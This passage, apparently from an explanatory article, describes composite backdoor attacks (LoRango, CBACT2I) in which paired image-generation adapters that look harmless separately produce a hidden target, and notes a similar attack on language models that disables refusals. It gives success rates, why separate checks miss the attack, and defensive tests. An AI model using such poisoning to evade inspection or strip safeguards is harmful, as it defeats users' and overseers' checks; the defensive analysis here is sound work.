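| LoRango, SDXL | Two adapters | No | 98.7% | 2.8% and 3.4% |

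LoRango's effect is specific to the matching pair. In a set of four pairs, mismatched adapters shifted the picture towards the target in 0.5% of cases. Loading four unrelated adapters alongside a matching pair left the success rate between 87% and 99%, depending on the target. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 (95%) and FLUX (80%), though with only 20 images each.

### What separate checks can miss

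A site that tests each LoRango adapter separately will see mostly normal pictures, and a detector that looks for a trigger in the prompt will fail because the prompt doesn't contain one. *LoRango* cites a similar attack on language models, in which adapters that seem harmless individually stop a model from refusing dangerous requests when someone combines them.

Separate checks can still help. In the LoRango tests, clean adapters never produced the target, while poisoned ones produced it at least 2.8% of the time. At that rate, a batch of 100 pictures has a 94% chance of containing at least one example. But an inspector who doesn't know the target may dismiss one strange picture as an ordinary mistake.

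Testing every combination in advance is impractical because 1,000 adapters form 499,500 pairs, not counting groups of three or different strengths. An image-generation service can instead test the combination a user has loaded. It could compare a few images made with all the loaded adapters together to images made with each adapter alone, and look for content that neither the prompt nor any single adapter explains.

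A few ordinary prompts should be enough to detect LoRango's matching pair of adapters, because the pair changes nearly every picture. If someone merges the pair into one adapter at full strength, testing that adapter should also reveal the change. CBACT2I is harder to find this way because it also needs the right trigger, but replacing either the text encoder or the denoiser with a clean copy disables it.
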